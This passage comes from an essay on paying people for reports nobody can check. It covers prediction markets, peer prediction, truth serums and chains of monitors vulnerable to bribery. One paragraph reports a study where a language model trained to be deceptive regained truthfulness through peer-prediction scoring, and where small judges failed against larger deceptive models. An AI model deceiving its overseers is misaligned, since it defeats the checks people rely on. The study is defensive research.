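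Scoring people against the next forecast would not work, because the next forecaster believes what he reads. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster whose signal will put her estimate at either 49% or 99%, and whose successor knows almost nothing. Suppose her signal points to 49%. If she reports 49%, the successor stays near it, and she gets about −0.69 under a simple logarithmic score. If she reports 99%, the successor believes her and also says about 99%, and she gets about −0.06. She gains by lying because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two hesitant forecasts that agree.

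This temptation disappears if the final forecaster has seen enough other evidence to outweigh the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how many later signals this takes. For signals that are right two times in three, as in the supplement trials, their formula gives six, so the last six forecasters would get the flat fee. Each earlier forecaster does best by stating his real belief if all the others state theirs. The proof requires that the forecasters share the same initial beliefs and that their signals are independent once the true answer is given. If they had all read the same misleading article, the final forecast would repeat the article's error.

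Because the market ends at random, the last few forecasters, who receive the flat fee, cannot know that they are near the end, so they have the same reason to be honest as everyone else. If the organiser wants to score 20 forecasters on average, the market should end after each forecast with probability 1/26. Every forecaster then has a 79% chance that at least six more will follow. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the random ending a clever trick for controlling the last trader, who would otherwise have great power over everyone's payments. It adds that such a market would be harder to run if anyone could join without permission.

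Earlier proposals to settle a market by its own price were easier to manipulate. The post *self resolving prediction markets*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a trader who has an outside reason to want a high price and buys until he gets it. In an ordinary market, others could profit by trading against him, because payments would eventually depend on the truth. If payments depend on the price instead, others have no reliable reward for correcting it. In Srinivasan and colleagues' equilibrium, later forecasters have a reason to correct a false forecast if they have evidence against it. But the equilibrium assumes that nobody has an outside interest in the result, so the organiser would still need to outbid a sponsor who did.

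Other designs change what settles the market. In *Evidence Markets* (2026), participants can submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the organiser uses the evidence to settle the market. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a market for scientific questions in which gains and losses depend only on the information experts provide. Both designs still need a way to tell whether information is genuine.

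### When each forecast costs money

The forecasters in Srinivasan and colleagues' paper are witnesses in the sense used here, because they already have their signals when they arrive. The paper leaves costly signals to future work, and Strulovici's analysis suggests where the difficulty with them would lie.

A signal can improve a forecast only a little once the market forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the organiser sets the stakes so that a signal right two times in three is worth 100 to a forecaster when the market stands at 50%. At 89% the same signal is worth only about 40, and at 99.2% about 3. If signals cost 100, forecasters soon stop buying them and repeat the current forecast. The final forecast then contains less new evidence than the scoring rule requires, which weakens the incentives of earlier forecasters.

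Strulovici's payments avoid this by rewarding surprising reports more as the public grows surer. An organiser could do something similar in the market by raising the stakes as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%. The stakes would also have to be about 27% higher to allow for the chance of a flat fee.

The number of forecasters must also have no known limit. Suppose everyone knows that only 100 people have access to a signal. The 95th knows he will get the flat fee, so he will not pay for his signal. The incentive then unravels as it did with the 1,000 bottles. If signals are free, a forecaster on a flat fee loses nothing by being honest, but a small private preference, like those of Strulovici's witnesses, would be enough to determine what he reports.

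### Experts who do not know their place in the queue

A client with a fixed number of experts can still keep them unsure who is last by hiding their order. In *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, Shen (2025) studied a client who must choose between two actions and has some private information about which is right. The client visits experts one at a time. Each secretly decides whether to pay for a signal, then recommends an action. The client hires one expert for a fixed fee to carry out the action that expert recommended. The experts care only about being hired and the cost of investigating.

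An expert who knew he was the last would have no reason to investigate, because the client would have consulted him only if the question was still open, and whatever he recommended would settle it. Shen shows that the client does best to tell the experts nothing about earlier visits and to stop once the remaining experts could no longer change the decision. An expert then knows that he has probably come early in the queue, and that he has a good chance of being hired if his advice matches the final decision.

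Suppose three experts have signals that are right 60% of the time, the client's own information is right 70% of the time, and the fee is 10,000. The client follows their own information as soon as one expert agrees with it, and goes against it only if all three disagree. Under Shen's conditions, visiting the experts one at a time in a secret order can support honest investigation when it costs each expert up to about 298. If the client asks all three at once, the limit is about 167, because each expert has more rivals for the job.

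This does not contradict Strulovici's impossibility result, even though the number of experts is fixed. The experts do not see one another's reports, so Strulovici's fourth condition fails. The client can also compare the reports with its own information, which did not come from a paid expert.

The arrangement can fail if the client is too sure of that information. Suppose the same three experts think the client's information is right at most 53% of the time, while the client thinks it is right more than 60% of the time. Shen proves that no arrangement of this kind can then get all three to investigate and report honestly while ensuring that the client acts on the best evidence, however little effort investigating takes. The experts do better by guessing what the client already believes. Consulting many more experts can solve the problem, because each then has less chance of changing the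 client's decision.

### When everybody writes "yes"

Proposition 1 shows that an honest equilibrium exists, but not that investigators will choose it. In the supplement example, a laboratory that expects all the others to write "yes" without running a trial does best to write "yes" too. If they all do this and the federation still treats the reports as honest, the inquiry ends after three reports. With a fine of 500, the first laboratory collects 340, the second 110 and the third nothing.

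The laboratories prefer this empty equilibrium to honest work. An honest laboratory earns 100 on average and spends it all on the trial. In the empty equilibrium, the first two laboratories are certain to be paid and make no effort. A federation that realised what was happening could refuse to count the reports, but it sees only three words, which honest laboratories might also have sent.

Srinivasan and colleagues' market is better in this respect. It pays forecasters for improving on the previous forecast, so repeating that forecast earns nothing. If everyone gives the same uninformative forecast, only the first forecaster can earn anything from the score. This is still an equilibrium, but it pays less than the honest one.

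Scoring every forecaster against the same final forecast limits what the organiser can lose. If the organiser didn't wait for the end and instead scored each forecaster against someone a fixed even number of places later, the forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100%. Each would completely reverse the previous forecast and agree perfectly with the later one, and the formula would give them an unlimited payment.

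There is little evidence on how people behave under such rules. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviewed more than 25 ways of paying for reports that nobody can check. The evidence that they make people more truthful was sparse and generally weak, partly because participants found most of them hard to understand. An incentive based on later investigators' beliefs is of little use if the current investigator cannot work out what it rewards.

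### Replication in science

Scientific careers resemble Strulovici's payment rule in some ways. A surprising result that others confirm brings more credit than one everybody expected, and a scientist whose findings repeatedly fail to replicate may lose her reputation.

But scientists usually collect most of the reward before anyone has checked their work. When a journal publishes a result, the author gets a post or a grant, and rarely loses it if a replication fails years later. In the supplement example, this would be like paying the first laboratory as soon as it delivers its report, which would give it no reason to run the trial.

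Replications are also rare. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty found in 2012 that about 1% of the articles in a hundred leading psychology journals since 1900 were replications. Mueller-Langer and colleagues found a share of about 0.1% in fifty leading economics journals between 1974 and 2014. Both counts mostly predate the large replication projects of the past decade, and they measure the share of articles that are replications, not the share of findings that somebody checks. Still, they suggest that ordinary research has been far from the model, in which every report before the verdict leads to another investigation.

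Rewards and fines would have to be larger to make up for the missing checks. If only one inquiry in a hundred continued to a verdict and the others led to no rewards or fines, the fine for a trial that cost 100 would rise from 500 to 50,000, and the largest reward from 2,125 to 212,500. That fine would be 500 times the cost of the trial, and no university fines its researchers that heavily because later studies disagree with their results.

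Under Strulovici's rule, a laboratory that confirms a lead of two earns nothing, but it still runs the trial because a negative result could earn it a large reward if further laboratories take up the disagreement. The usual complaint that replication brings little credit therefore does not quite identify the problem. In science, a failed replication often leads to an argument about whether the second team did the experiment properly, and nobody runs the third and fourth experiments that could settle it. Without those experiments, the second team gets neither the reward nor the fine.

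Forsell and colleagues accidentally came close to using a self-resolving market for replication. According to Lehmann, they set up prediction markets in which psychologists bet on the outcomes of Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published experiments. The markets predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid the psychologists according to the final market prices instead of the results, and none of them objected. We can learn little from this about whether such a market would produce honest forecasts, because the psychologists placed their bets expecting to be paid according to the results.

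## Comparing reports made at the same time

Two bottles are enough to support honest work if neither laboratory sees the other's report before writing its own. Suppose the federation sends bottle A to one laboratory and bottle B to another on the same day, and each must submit its report before it can find out what the other wrote. The laboratory with bottle B can no longer write whatever it likes without risk, because the other report may contradict it.

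The federation pays each laboratory R if the two words agree and nothing if they differ. With an even prior and tests that are right 90% of the time, a laboratory that expects the other to report honestly will find testing worthwhile once R reaches 3.125 times the cost of the test, or 312.50 for a test that costs 100, as before. Each laboratory now has a reason to test if the other does, whereas the first had no honest report to match when they reported in turn.

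Strulovici calls this arrangement *parallel monitoring*. It drops only the last of his four conditions, that the agents report in turn. He notes that journals do something similar when they send a paper to several referees, although referees have more complicated motives than a wish to agree.

### When one answer is much more common

Now suppose that only one athlete in ten dopes. An honest laboratory then reports "clean" 82% of the time, so a laboratory that always writes "clean" without testing its sample agrees with the honest one 82% of the time. Two honest laboratories also agree 82% of the time. A flat payment for agreement, however large, therefore gives neither laboratory a reason to test.

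The same difficulty affects a computer game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish designed in 2004, in which two players score by giving a picture the same label. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by writing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

The federation can solve the problem by paying more for agreement on the rare answer. A positive test raises the chance that the other laboratory also has a positive from 18% to 50%, and a negative test lowers it to 11%. Suppose the federation pays each laboratory x if both write "clean" and y if both write "doped". Against an honest partner, a laboratory that tests and reports honestly expects to earn 0.73x + 0.09y minus the cost of the test. One that always writes "clean" expects 0.82x, and one that always writes "doped" expects 0.18y. All three strategies earn the same on average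 if x is 3.125 times the cost of the test and y is about 14.2 times the cost. For a test that costs 100, these payments are 312.50 and about 1,424, and each strategy earns 256.25 on average. If the federation raises both payments by the same percentage, honest testing earns the most.

These payments are inversely proportional to how often honest laboratories give each answer. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) uses the same principle to build a general rule for measurements and opinions that a website collects from many people.

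The federation has to know roughly how common doping is. With these payments, a laboratory does better to write "clean" every time if the true share is 5%, and "doped" every time if it is 15%. Multiplying both payments by 2.5 would make honest testing the best choice in both cases.

### Predicting another report

Rules that score a report against other agents' reports are called *peer prediction*. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. It treats each report as a forecast of another report, rather than checking whether the two agree. In the doping example, if a laboratory writes "doped", the federation treats this as a forecast that the other laboratory will write "doped" with probability 50%. If it writes "clean", the forecast probability of "doped" is 11%. The federation then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the other laboratory's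 word in place of the truth, so a laboratory does best by writing the word that matches its test.

This works with any number of possible answers, as long as each one leads to a different forecast. Under the quadratic rule, R would have to be about 3,650 to cover a test that costs 100. But a laboratory that wrote "clean" without testing would receive about 85% of this sum on average, so the federation could reduce its expense by deducting a fixed amount from every payment, without weakening the incentive.

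The underlying idea appeared earlier, in a 1988 study by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean of a seller who does not know what an item is worth to the bidders. If the bidders' private valuations are correlated, the seller can attach to each bid a side bet on what the others will bid. On average, the bet breaks even for a bidder who reports truthfully and loses money for one who does not. These bidders already want the item, and the bet only adjusts what they pay. The laboratories want only money, so their whole incentive comes from the bet.

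*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) stresses that peer prediction needs a statistical link between an agent's signal and the report used to score him. Without it, an agent can do at least as well by sending the same report every time. The link is missing when the laboratories work in sequence.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's rule also requires the federation to know the prior and the accuracy of the tests. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking each respondent for his own answer and for a prediction of what share of the others will give each answer. His answer earns a high score if it is more common than the respondents predicted. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

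Suppose that a very large number of laboratories each test some of the same athlete's urine, and again one athlete in ten dopes. Laboratories with a positive result predict that 50% of laboratories will write "doped", and the others predict 11%. If the athlete doped, 90% write "doped" and the mean prediction is 43%, so "doped" scores about 0.74 and "clean" about −1.67. If the athlete is clean, 10% write "doped" and the mean prediction is 13%, so "doped" scores about −0.24 and "clean" about 0.07.

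A laboratory with a positive result thinks the athlete is equally likely to be doped or clean. It expects 0.25 from writing "doped" and −0.80 from writing "clean". A laboratory with a negative result is almost sure the athlete is clean, and expects 0.05 from writing "clean" and −0.23 from writing "doped". Each does best by reporting its result, even though a laboratory with a positive result does not expect to be in the majority.

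The incentive fades if respondents already know how the answers will divide, because they then learn nothing new about anyone else's answer from their own. It also weakens when people give the same answer for different reasons. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) mentions both limits in its notes on Prelec's method.

### Agreeing on "doped" in advance

With payments of 312.50 and 1,424, an honest laboratory earns an average of 256.25 after paying for its test. If both laboratories report "doped" for every athlete without testing, each earns 1,424 every time. This is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than five times as much as honesty because laboratories also receive the large payment for a rare positive when they both invent it.

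This problem also occurs in the simple case with an even prior. At the minimum payment, honest laboratories earn 156.25 on average, while laboratories that always write the same word earn 312.50. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), early peer prediction rules had uninformative equilibria that paid better than honesty.

Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proposed a partial solution in 2009. With at least four agents, the payment can depend on all the other reports and be highest for an agent who agrees with most but not all of them. Agents who all give the same report then earn little. Other patterns, such as three agents who always write "doped" and a fourth who always writes "clean", may still pay well, but they are harder for agents to arrange without talking to each other.

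### Using many athletes at once

Rules that cover many tasks can remove the profit from always writing the same word. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published an early rule of this kind in 2013. Suppose the two laboratories test samples from many athletes. For each athlete, the federation pays R if the two reports agree. It then deducts R if the first laboratory's report on a second athlete matches the other's report on a third.

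Two laboratories that always write "doped" agree every time, whether their reports are about the same athlete or different ones, so they earn nothing. If one athlete in ten dopes, honest laboratories agree 82% of the time on the same athlete but only about 70% on different ones. Honest testing therefore earns a laboratory about 0.115R per athlete on average, and R has to be about 868 to cover a test that costs 100. A laboratory that doesn't test earns zero on average whatever it writes, even if the other one is honest. The federation doesn't need to know how many athletes dope.

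The rule's designer does need to know that honest reports tend to agree. If they tended to disagree, a laboratory would earn more by reversing its results. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, asked how many tasks a rule needs to work without this knowledge. They required that unrelated reports earn zero on average and that no agent can raise the average payment by distorting what he saw. For questions with two answers, they proved that with three tasks or fewer, only rules that always pay zero on average meet these requirements. With four or five tasks, there is essentially only one other rule, which Yuqing Kong had already found. With six or more tasks, there are others.

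Kong's rule for four athletes divides them into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both laboratories call the same athlete doped and the other clean, −1 if each laboratory accuses a different athlete, and 0 in every other case. The federation multiplies the two scores and pays the product times a fixed sum. Two laboratories that report the same result for every athlete score 0. If one athlete in ten dopes, the product of two honest laboratories' scores averages only 0.013, so the fixed sum would have to be about 30,100 to cover four tests that cost 100 each. A laboratory would win this sum in fewer than one case in fifty, and would sometimes have to pay it as a fine. With more athletes, the payments vary less.

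Such large and rare payments matter because the proofs assume that agents care only about their average payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that truthful reporting may no longer be an equilibrium if agents value money differently. Suppose a laboratory facing the payments of 312.50 and 1,424 only wants to avoid going unpaid. It has an 82% chance of payment whether it tests or always writes "clean", so it skips the test to save the cost. The paper develops rules under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

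Even with many tasks, agents can coordinate on something other than the evidence. Suppose the laboratories know the athletes' names and both write "doped" for everyone whose surname comes in the first half of the alphabet. Their reports always agree when they are about the same athlete, and agree half the time when they are about different athletes. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule this earns them 0.5R per athlete, more than four times what honest testing is worth, and they don't have to test anything. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* acknowledges that coordinating on an unintended signal can pay better than the truth. The federation could hide the names, but it would also have to hide everything else that both laboratories could see without opening the sample bottles.

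### Candy and clowns

Theory does not predict which equilibrium people will choose. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser expected most people to settle on honesty, because they could not easily communicate or because they had ethical preferences. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with nearly 2,000 workers on MTurk.

In the game, the players were children collecting Halloween candy from the same house. The house was equally likely to be one of two types. In one type, 20% of the candy was M&M's and the rest was gummy bears, while in the other, 70% was M&M's. Each player privately received one piece and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid according to a table that compared the players' claims. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds without talking, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. Each player's bonus was his average payment per round.

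| Payment rule | Pay if all claim the same candy | Average pay for honesty | Games that ended with all claiming the same candy | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's pay best | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Both candies pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | Not an equilibrium | None |
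| Unanimity pays badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

In the second version, players favoured reporting gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and several said afterwards that this was deliberate. The last two versions used Jurca and Faltings's method to discourage unanimous claims. It did so, but it did not make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of them used a strategy close to guessing, perhaps because they found the payment table too complicated.

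Another group received a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm where honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting.

This comparison is less clear than it looks, because the people on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims. All the players were also witnesses, who could see their candy without having to work. A flat payment gives a witness no reason to lie, but an investigator on a flat fee saves money by not looking. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that Gao and colleagues told the players only the payments, while somebody running a real survey would encourage them to be truthful. The experiment shows that ordinary people can find the profitable false equilibrium without talking to each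 other, if they play together often enough.

### Paying people to look

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested a simpler rule on people who had to work for their information. Someone who answers "yes" receives the share of people who answered "yes" minus the share that everyone expected beforehand, multiplied by a fixed sum. Someone who answers "no" receives the negative of that amount. If the answers are unanimous, nobody receives anything. A group could avoid this by having one member give the other answer and compensating him.

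The 210 participants, all students in the United States, saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A virtual coin toss had made one box in each pair the "actual" one, and participants had to pick that box. Before picking, they could count the zeros in a grid of digits to see a ball from the actual box. One group received a flat £3.25. A second group also gained 20p for each correct pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. A third group bet on one another's picks for similar stakes.

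Many participants who were paid a flat fee still counted the grids. The share of grids counted rose about 16 percentage points when participants bet on peers, with a margin of error from 5 to 27, and about 23 points when they were paid for accuracy. So the peer rule produced around two thirds of the increase that the federation could achieve if it knew the truth. Participants had much less chance to coordinate than Gao and colleagues' players, because they went through the ten pairs only once and could not see what the others had done.

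Baillon and colleagues also used the rule in a British survey during the Covid-19 pandemic, with eight questions about unsafe behaviour, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. More people admitted breaking the guidelines under peer betting than when paid a flat fee. Nobody could check their answers, but people had more reason to hide such behaviour than to invent it, so the extra admissions were probably true.

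In a 2012 study by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec, psychologists in the group scored with the Bayesian truth serum similarly admitted to more questionable research practices. But the researchers told them only that the scoring rule came from a paper in *Science* and rewarded honesty, without explaining how it worked, so the assurance may have produced the result rather than the incentive. Baillon and colleagues call this approach the "intimidation method".

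A large trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, has a related weakness. They recruited 1,284 people for ten forecasting tasks and told one group that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of proven forecasters. This group was more accurate than people without an incentive, but its members may have treated the panel as a stand-in for the truth. The panel also did not depend on them, so it gave them an outside standard that two laboratories scoring each other would lack.

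In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets on a public polling platform. Peer prediction can also be used for questions that nobody will ever settle.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It scores each model's answer by how much that answer helps a separate model, the "expert", to predict another model's answer. Earlier training had made one model, with 8 billion parameters, deceptive. Retraining it to prefer high-scoring answers restored most of its lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. Asking a small model to judge the answers directly worked worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the size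 of the expert.

### A friend of the defendant

So far, each laboratory has known exactly what the other wants. Pei and Strulovici (2024), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, showed that a tiny doubt about this can destroy honest reporting. In one version of their example, two investigators can each pay to learn for certain whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the defendant is guilty, an investigation costs 100, and each investigator receives 1,000 if their reports agree. The court follows the reports if they agree and tosses a coin if they differ.

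Now suppose a whole number is drawn at random. The probability of 0 is 1%, and each later number is 1% less likely than the one before. If the number is 0, the first investigator is a friend of the defendant and wants an acquittal no matter what. Otherwise both investigators care only about money. The first investigator knows whether the number is 0. If it isn't, he knows only which pair it belongs to: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The second investigator also knows only which pair the number belongs to, but his pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on. The numbers are a way to describe what each investigator believes about the other.

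Suppose the second investigator learns that the number is 0 or 1. Since 0 is slightly more likely, he thinks there is a 50.25% chance that the first investigator is the defendant's friend and will write "innocent" regardless. Even if the first is honest when he is not the friend, the second expects 801 from writing "innocent" without looking and only 699 from an honest investigation, so he writes "innocent".

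If the first investigator then learns that the number is 1 or 2, he knows that he is not biased. But he thinks it slightly more likely than not that the number is 1, in which case the second investigator will write "innocent" whatever the facts are, so he writes "innocent" too. The same reasoning applies to 2 or 3, then to 3 or 4, and so on. In 99 cases out of 100 neither investigator is biased, and usually both know it. Yet in the only equilibrium, they always write "innocent" and never investigate. Making the 1% smaller does not help, because the lower number in each pair is still slightly more likely.

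### A rule that contains the damage

Pei and Strulovici fix this by treating the two verdicts differently. Under their *status quo rule*, the court convicts if both investigators write "guilty" and acquits otherwise. The investigators still receive nothing if their reports differ, but receive more for agreeing on "guilty" than for agreeing on "innocent". In the example, payments of 800 and 200 satisfy the conditions.

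The second investigator, who thinks it 50.25% likely that the first is biased, now expects about 179 from an honest investigation and 160 from writing "innocent" without looking, so he investigates. He would give up only if he thought bias more than 55% likely. A different distribution of the numbers could lead him to give up, but the doubt would spread further only if each number were at least 18% less likely than the one before. The chances that it spreads therefore shrink quickly and add up to at most 5.5% if the chance of bias is 1%.

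A first investigator who wants a conviction cannot get one by lying. If the defendant is innocent and the second investigator says so, the court acquits regardless of what the first one reports. By lying, he would only lose the payment for agreeing on "innocent". That payment is worth 120 on average and the investigation costs 100, so he investigates and reports truthfully, however strong his bias.

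This argument fails if the biased investigator is also incompetent, or finds investigating extremely expensive. Since he can't tell whether the defendant is guilty, he writes "guilty" every time to avoid preventing a conviction. The higher payment for agreeing on "guilty" can then lead everyone else to write it too.

Pei and Strulovici deal with such people by adding a third message, which amounts to confessing a bias in favour of conviction. It affects the verdict in the same way as "guilty" but earns a different payment. In the example, the investigators could each receive 2,900 if both write "guilty" and 2,350 if both write "innocent". They would receive 2,000 if at least one of them confesses and neither writes "guilty", and nothing if only one writes "guilty". An incompetent investigator who wants a conviction then expects at most 1,160 from writing "guilty" and at least 1,200 from confessing,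 so he confesses. The others are not tempted to imitate him, because they earn more by agreeing on either of the other messages. The method works only if one verdict is more likely than the other beforehand.

With the payments above, this extra protection raises the average amount each honest investigator receives from 440 under the simpler rule to 2,570. Pei and Strulovici do not claim that their payments are the lowest possible. They prove that no rule with a finite number of messages can work against every kind of bias unless bias is very unlikely.

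An investigator must also care only about the verdict and the money, not about what he reports. Pei and Strulovici think this assumption is reasonable when reports are private. It is less reasonable for a laboratory that enjoys the publicity its own report brings when it catches a cheat. Such a laboratory gains from reporting "doped" even when the federation clears the athlete, and the status quo rule does not stop the laboratory's influence from spreading.

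### The equilibrium that always remains

Even the improved rule has an equilibrium in which nobody investigates. Pei and Strulovici prove this for every rule with finitely many messages, if investigating has a cost and the agents' preferences are truth-independent. If one investigator's message does not depend on the facts, neither the verdict nor the payments give the other a reason to learn them. If the two had to choose their messages without investigating, their game would have an equilibrium, possibly with random choices, because John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has one. That is also an equilibrium of the full game, in which they can investigate, because neither would gain by doing so.

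Banerjee and Chen could secure the right outcome in every equilibrium because their witnesses already knew the fact and might hold documents that nobody could forge. When agents must make an effort to investigate and can offer only their word, a designer can make the empty equilibrium less profitable but cannot remove it. Srinivasan and colleagues score against a final forecast, so agents earn nothing in such an equilibrium. They know of only one other peer prediction rule for a single task that has this effect.

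Still, this limit is much weaker than the one on successive investigators. When two laboratories test A and B at the same time, an honest equilibrium exists alongside the empty ones, and the federation can hope the laboratories choose it.

### When only one investigator can find the evidence

One of Strulovici's practical objections to parallel monitoring concerns evidence that only one investigator can find, such as a murder weapon. If two detectives each search one half of a field and one finds the weapon, the other will find nothing. Paying them for agreement would therefore reward the successful detective for hiding the weapon.

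The federation's method can be reversed to deal with this, at least in theory. Suppose a search costs 100. A detective receives 400 if he reports a find and the other reports nothing, and 1,200 if he reports nothing and the other reports a find. If his partner is honest, he earns 300 on average by searching and reporting truthfully, the same as by always giving either answer without searching. Raising both payments in the same proportion then makes honesty his best choice. But the detectives can do better by agreeing that one will always report a find and the other never will. No such scheme works if only one detective has access to the field, because the other's report then carries no information.

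A single phone call between the laboratories can also undo the arrangement. If the laboratory with bottle A reveals its result early, the laboratory with bottle B can copy it without testing, and the reports are again sequential. Sealed envelopes may prevent this in a doping control. Strulovici points out that at a crime scene, it may be difficult to keep several investigators from speaking to one another or picking up hints from the witnesses they all question.

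The federation may itself want a particular result. Because it collects both reports, it can secretly tell the laboratories what to write, and they have good reason to obey because matching reports earn the reward. An athlete whom both laboratories falsely accuse has no bottle left to prove them wrong. Somebody would have to check the federation, and because that person would report after the federation had acted, he would need a separate incentive.

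## Investigating the investigators

Whoever checks the federation examines what the federation did, not the athlete's urine. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a Nobel Prize lecture in economics, discusses this kind of checking. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put a wife under guard because nobody could trust the guards. A second set of guards could watch the first, but someone would then have to watch the second, and so on without end. A character in Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

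### Three guards in a circle

Hurwicz suggested that a loop could replace the endless series of guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three guards are enough for each to be watched.

Hurwicz says the loop works if watching someone makes him behave truthfully. This assumes away most of the problem, because his guards have no payoffs, spend no effort watching and cannot bribe one another. If watching takes effort and guard 3 stops watching, guard 2 can stop too, and so can guard 1.

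Strulovici objects that the loop invites collusion, because each guard has some power over the person who watches him. If guard 2 threatens to report guard 1 for theft, guard 1 can threaten to report guard 3 unless guard 3 turns against guard 2. The three could also divide the treasure. Strulovici adds that real monitors rarely answer to the people they monitor, even indirectly.

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, model the costs of mutual discipline. A group uses costly punishments to make its members act against their individual interests, for example by contributing to a shared project. If each member benefits enough from the project, this discipline can make everyone contribute in a group of any size. Without it, only small groups contribute. But a group can use the same discipline for any shared aim. Guards who profit from a safe treasure could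 use it to keep one another awake, but if they preferred to steal the treasure, they could use it against anyone who informs on them.

Hurwicz relied on the loop but also believed in *intervenors*, people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have the power to stop it in others. He also gave examples that do not need intervenors. In one, voters can dismiss an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates. In another, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials then organised a sting operation, which led to arrests and helped the officials' careers.

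In both examples, self-interest stops the corruption. But voters have to learn from other people's reports which officials are corrupt, and a sting helps a career only if such reports convince people that it caught the guilty.

### Selling silence

Strulovici's 2021 model replaces the loop with a chain in which each new monitor checks the previous one. An official may have committed a crime. The first monitor can investigate him at a cost c, and if the official is guilty, an investigation finds proof with probability λ. The monitor then either accuses the official or reports finding nothing, which closes the case. After an accusation, a second monitor can investigate whether the first had proof. If the second accuses the first of inventing it, a third examines the second, and so on.

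When someone makes an accusation, the accuser receives a reward and the accused pays a fine. Suppose the first monitor invented his accusation and will pay a fine of 3 if the second monitor exposes him. The second would receive a reward of 2 for exposing him, so both are better off if the second accepts a bribe of 2.50 to keep quiet. The second monitor's reward must be at least 3 to prevent such bribes.

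It must be higher still if the third monitor might accuse him falsely. In general, the reward R of monitor n must satisfy

Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αPₙ,

where Pₙ₋₁ is the fine he can impose on the monitor before him, Pₙ is the fine he may have to pay himself, and α is the chance that the next monitor wrongly accuses him.

But a reward of 3 also gives the second monitor a reason to accuse the first without investigating. Only the fine he would pay if the third monitor accused him can deter him. The third monitor may not investigate, or may investigate and find nothing, so a liar sometimes escapes. If a liar has a 90% chance of paying, the fine must be at least 3.33. The third monitor could then sell his silence for up to 3.33, so his reward must be at least that much. The fine that deters him must be higher still, and so on up the chain.

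How fast the rewards grow depends on β, the probability that the next monitor investigates and reports truthfully. When he does, a liar escapes the fine with probability 1 − λ, so the liar's chance of paying it is at most 1 − (1 − λ)β. Each reward must therefore be at least 1/(1 − (1 − λ)β) times the one before.

This growth would die out if β could shrink towards zero further up the chain. But a monitor who investigates instead of making a blind accusation pays c, and what he gains is a lower risk of the fine. This gain is at most βP, so β must be at least c/P. If no reward can exceed a cap R̄, no fine can exceed it either, because the next monitor's reward must at least match the fine. So β is at least c/R̄, and rewards must grow in every round by a factor of at least

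G = 1/(1 − (1 − λ)c/R̄).

Suppose an investigation costs 1, the cap is 10 and an investigation detects wrongdoing half the time. Then β is at least 10% and G is 1/0.95, so rewards grow by at least 5.3% a round. A reward that starts at 1 passes the cap after 45 rounds.

Rewards must actually grow faster than this, because the calculation ignores some of the monitor's risks. Since an investigation succeeds at most half the time, a monitor needs a reward of at least 2 to cover his cost. If we apply Strulovici's conditions fully to these numbers, rewards must start at 2 or more and grow by at least 25% a round, so they pass the cap after eight rounds.

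The chain therefore eventually reaches a monitor who will not investigate truthfully, because no permitted reward is large enough. Each earlier monitor then loses the incentive to investigate truthfully, back to the first. Strulovici proves that if detection is imperfect and rewards are bounded, no monitor ever investigates truthfully in any *collusion-free* equilibrium, meaning one in which rewards are high enough to prevent bribes. If rewards are too low, monitors take bribes to hide every real discovery, and the public hears only invented accusations.

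The evidence in this chain never runs out, so bribery causes the failure, not attrition. As with the 1,000 bottles, however, the failure may start from events that almost never happen. If investigations in the same example detect 99% of wrongdoing, rewards take more than 2,000 rounds to reach the cap, and in each round a new monitor would have to accuse the previous one of lying.

### When bribes are difficult

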